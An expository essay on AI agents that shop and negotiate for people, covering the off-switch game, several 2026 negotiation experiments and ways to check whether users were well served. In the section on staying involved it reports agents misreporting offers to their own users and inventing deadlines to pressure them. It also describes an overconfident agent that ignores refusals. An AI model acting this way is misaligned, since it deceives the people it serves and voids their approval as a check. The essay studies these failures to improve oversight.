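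In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot, which starts with no idea of θ, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. If the human makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, the robot infers a clear preference and makes 90 more, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human does better overall by giving up 0.04 at the start to show the robot that the preference is slight.

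People who know that an agent is learning from them may therefore choose differently from how they would alone. A traveller might turn down a good layover so that the agent doesn't start booking layovers every month. An agent that assumes each booking is the traveller's favourite will misread the refusal.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues ask when a robot should let a human stop it. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for permission. They prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm.

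In the flight example, suppose the agent will book the direct flight by default and is considering a switch to the cheap one. Switching gains 40 if the user is a money-saver and loses 70 if the user is a time-saver, so switching without permission is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 70 = −4 on average. If the agent proposes the switch and waits for an answer, money-savers agree and time-savers refuse, so proposing is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24 on average.

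The argument weakens if the user often chooses badly. As with the earlier question about these flights, waiting is worth 52*r* − 28 when the reply is right with probability *r*, so waiting is better only when *r* is above about 54%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The destination is already known and the toddler doesn't understand driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

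It also weakens if the agent's model of the user is wrong. The overconfident agent is 95% sure the traveller is a money-saver when the right figure is 60%. If it correctly expects the traveller to reply accurately 90% of the time, it calculates that switching at once is worth 34.5 and waiting is worth 33.85, so it doesn't wait. In fact, switching at once is worth −4 and waiting 18.8. This agent ignores the traveller even when asking has no downside, because it estimates that a refusal is more likely to be the traveller's mistake than its own.

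Making the agent as unsure as possible would not solve this, because an agent with no idea what the user wants can't make a useful proposal. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The game leaves out other sources of information. For example, an agent that expects to learn the answer from the traveller's email may have less reason to wait for a reply.

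More importantly here, these games also assume that the human knows what they want, even if they can't write it down. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still starts from a human who knows the objective and a robot that doesn't. A traveller who has never weighed money against hours in an airport doesn't have that knowledge. The agent may still be right to wait, because it would be spending the traveller's money and time.

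### One goal, many instructions

An instruction may also contain things that its writer did not mean as preferences. *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Imas, Lee and Misra, tested this with a negotiation over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. Participants wrote one set of instructions for an AI agent buying the car and another for an agent selling it. If the agents reached no deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more when their agents won a larger share. They could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

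Everyone had the same goal and the same facts, so differences in results could not come from people wanting different things. Results still varied with who had written the instructions. Measured characteristics of the writers explained about 16.9% of the variation, although the agents had no access to those characteristics. A numerical summary of the instructions' text explained 63%. The results were at least as spread out as when people negotiated with one another directly, and better models made little difference.

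Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency". They also describe a "specification hazard", which arises because no instruction can cover every case and the person writing it can't see what the agent will pursue in the cases left out. Suppose a buyer writes "be friendly and meet them in the middle". The buyer may care about the seller's feelings, or may only be describing how they usually bargain. The agent will probably concede money either way. It could ask whether the buyer would pay more to stay on good terms with the seller, which is better than asking for a more detailed strategy.

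The 63% includes differences in bargaining skill as well as personality. The experiment also covered only a single price, and a poor instruction for a holiday could go wrong in more ways.

### Sixty-nine employees and a second snowboard

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used people's own possessions and real wishes. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees and gave each agent $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then traded on Slack without consulting anyone. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners exchanged the goods in person.

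Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. These price differences may somewhat overstate the gap in bargaining skill, because Opus may also have found better trading partners.

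Participants then saw their results from all four markets, without knowing which model had produced them. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus users were slightly more satisfied, but the difference could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

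That ranking is weaker evidence that people did not notice the difference than it looks. With only 28 people, the true share who would prefer the Opus results could be from about 40% to 80%. Some people may also have noticed the prices but cared more about what they had bought. The fairness ratings have a different limitation, because a seller can think $38 is fair for a broken bike without knowing that the buyer would have paid $65.

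Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for what people had asked for in the interview. Anthropic acknowledges that this seems to conflict with the car experiment. One possible reason is that Claude conducted every interview and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions, which may have removed many of the differences that matter when people write their own. The test also made only one comparison, between aggressive instructions and all others.

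One agent judged its owner's taste accurately but didn't know what the owner already had, so it bought a snowboard identical to the owner's. The owner would spot that mistake at once, so asking for approval or letting them cancel the purchase would have fixed it. Neither would have helped the owner of the bike, who had no way to see the missing $27.

A spending limit can prevent some of the larger errors. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900. A payment system that refused anything above $500 would have stopped the purchase, however the agent interpreted its instructions.

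### What the user gains by staying involved

The agents in Project Deal couldn't go back to their owners for advice. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same negotiations with and without a user to consult, in 11,200 simulated runs of seven games with eight models. Agents without a user received a full description of the preferences they represented, while agents with a user had to learn those preferences by talking to a simulated user, who also had to approve the final deal.

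The agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average, even though they started with less information. When the user had a proper conversation with the agent at the start and was passive afterward, the gain was 7.0%. When the user was passive throughout, replying only with messages such as "I'll leave it to you", there was no gain. A company that adds an approval button may therefore achieve little if its users press it without contributing anything. The agents also made no significant gain in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently. These games may be closer to buying a house than to haggling over a bike.

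However, the agents misled or wrongly pressured their own users in 14.3% of the games. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Another said it would complete the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. This behaviour did not correlate with the payouts, so someone looking only at results would miss it. It also makes user approval a weaker safeguard, because the user may be approving terms that nobody offered. An agent's interface could reduce the risk by showing the other side's actual offer next to the agent's summary. The users were simulated and a language model identified the misconduct, so the rate with real users may differ.

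### Which steps people hand over

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, observed 243 real people as they decided how much to delegate. In groups of three, they traded coloured chips whose value to each player the researchers had set. Each person played three games, with a different AI assistant in each:

- an adviser, which suggested a move for the player to send, change or ignore
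- a coach, which commented on the player's own draft
- a delegate, which made the move itself

All three used the same underlying model, and players could decline its help on any turn. Without AI, groups achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain from trade.

| Assistant | Change in the group's gain, in percentage points | Players who would choose it for another game |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 | 44% |
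| Coach | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 19% |

The remaining 21% wanted no assistant. Only the delegate's gain was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. The gain for individual players was smaller and also uncertain.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that people filtered out the assistant's best ideas. Players sent the adviser's proposals unchanged about 71% of the time, and when they did edit them, they made the trades more like those people make without help. The delegate tended to propose larger and less even trades that produced more for both sides.

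This is a favourable case for delegation, because the researchers had fixed the value of every chip and the assistant did not have to learn the players' tastes. The same filtering would catch errors when an agent has misunderstood its user. The players also could not have known that the AI outperformed most people at this game, so keeping control was a reasonable choice.

Players seem to have been more willing to let AI draft an offer than to let it accept or reject one. They used AI for 43% to 55% of their own offers, depending on the assistant, but for only 26% to 29% of their replies to other people's offers. As a game went on, they used AI about as often for offers but less often for replies.

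Shoppers may divide the work in a similar way, letting an agent search and draft while they keep the final decision, but chips with assigned values are very different from groceries or holidays. In Project Deal, 46% of respondents said they would pay for such a service, but they were volunteers from an AI company who had received $100 to trade with. Based on economic reasoning, Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt agents first where they already hire human ones, as in real estate and job search, and more readily when few features matter. This suggests that people will delegate selling a home before they delegate buying one.

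People's willingness to delegate a decision is also a poor guide to whether they can safely do so, since participants in the lottery experiment were little better than chance at picking the agent that best predicted their choices.

### Checking whether the user was well served

A designer can compare the agent's decisions with what the user later chooses. For example, some weeks after a booking, the software could show the user several similar trips, including the one the agent would have picked, without saying which it is. The agent should be held to a standard below 100%, because people don't always make the same choice twice. Suppose a user faces two options and picks their usual favourite 90% of the time. They will repeat their choice in only 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). Even an agent that always picks the favourite will match them only 90% of the time, so a score of 85% would be close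 to the best possible.

This check misses any mistake that the user shares with the agent. If neither knows about the suitcase fee, they will agree on the wrong ticket. The check can also reward an agent for its own influence, since a user who has spent a year in hotels the agent picked may now choose similar ones. Recording some of the user's choices before they first try the agent gives a baseline without that influence.

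The designer can also ask again once the outcome is known. After the trip, the traveller knows how nine hours in an airport felt and can say whether they would make the same booking again. This answer is more informative than a rating at purchase, which may reflect only a persuasive message. But it reflects luck as well as judgment. If one direct flight in ten runs badly late, some travellers will regret a booking that was right given what they knew at the time. Others will praise a careless booking because it happened to go well.

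Asking later also fails when the user can't see what they lost. The bike's owner could have waited a year and still been content with $38. The question should therefore give the user the missing comparison, such as the fact that the same ticket sold for $60 less that afternoon. Project Deal suggests that a general comparison isn't enough, because participants saw complete results from all four markets and still rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Comparing prices for the same item would have made the gap much easier to see.

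Losses of this kind are easiest to detect by comparison with a control. A company can randomly assign similar requests to different agents, or leave some users to shop for themselves, and compare prices, hours and refunds. Detecting small losses requires a large sample or a careful design. If sale prices have a standard deviation of $20, a company needs about 1,000 sales in each group to have a good chance of detecting a $2.50 difference. Anthropic could detect a $3.64 gap with only 44 items because it compared Opus's and Haiku's sale prices for the same item.

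A control group reveals only differences the company measures. If it measures prices and completed deals, a second snowboard at a good price counts as a success. The average can also hide a minority whom the agent serves badly, such as wheelchair users who keep getting tight connections. And if everyone trades in the same market, the agent may affect the control group too. In the chip games, players who made their own offers in groups with access to the delegate earned 21.6% more than players in groups without AI. That difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, comparing users and non-users within one market would understate the delegate's benefit.

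An agent can also do well on price while failing its user in other ways. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent could close every deal and still breach its duties to its user, for instance by revealing private information. Misreporting was unrelated to payouts in the experiments by Pan and colleagues, so to find it, a designer has to compare what the agent told its user with the record of what the other side offered.
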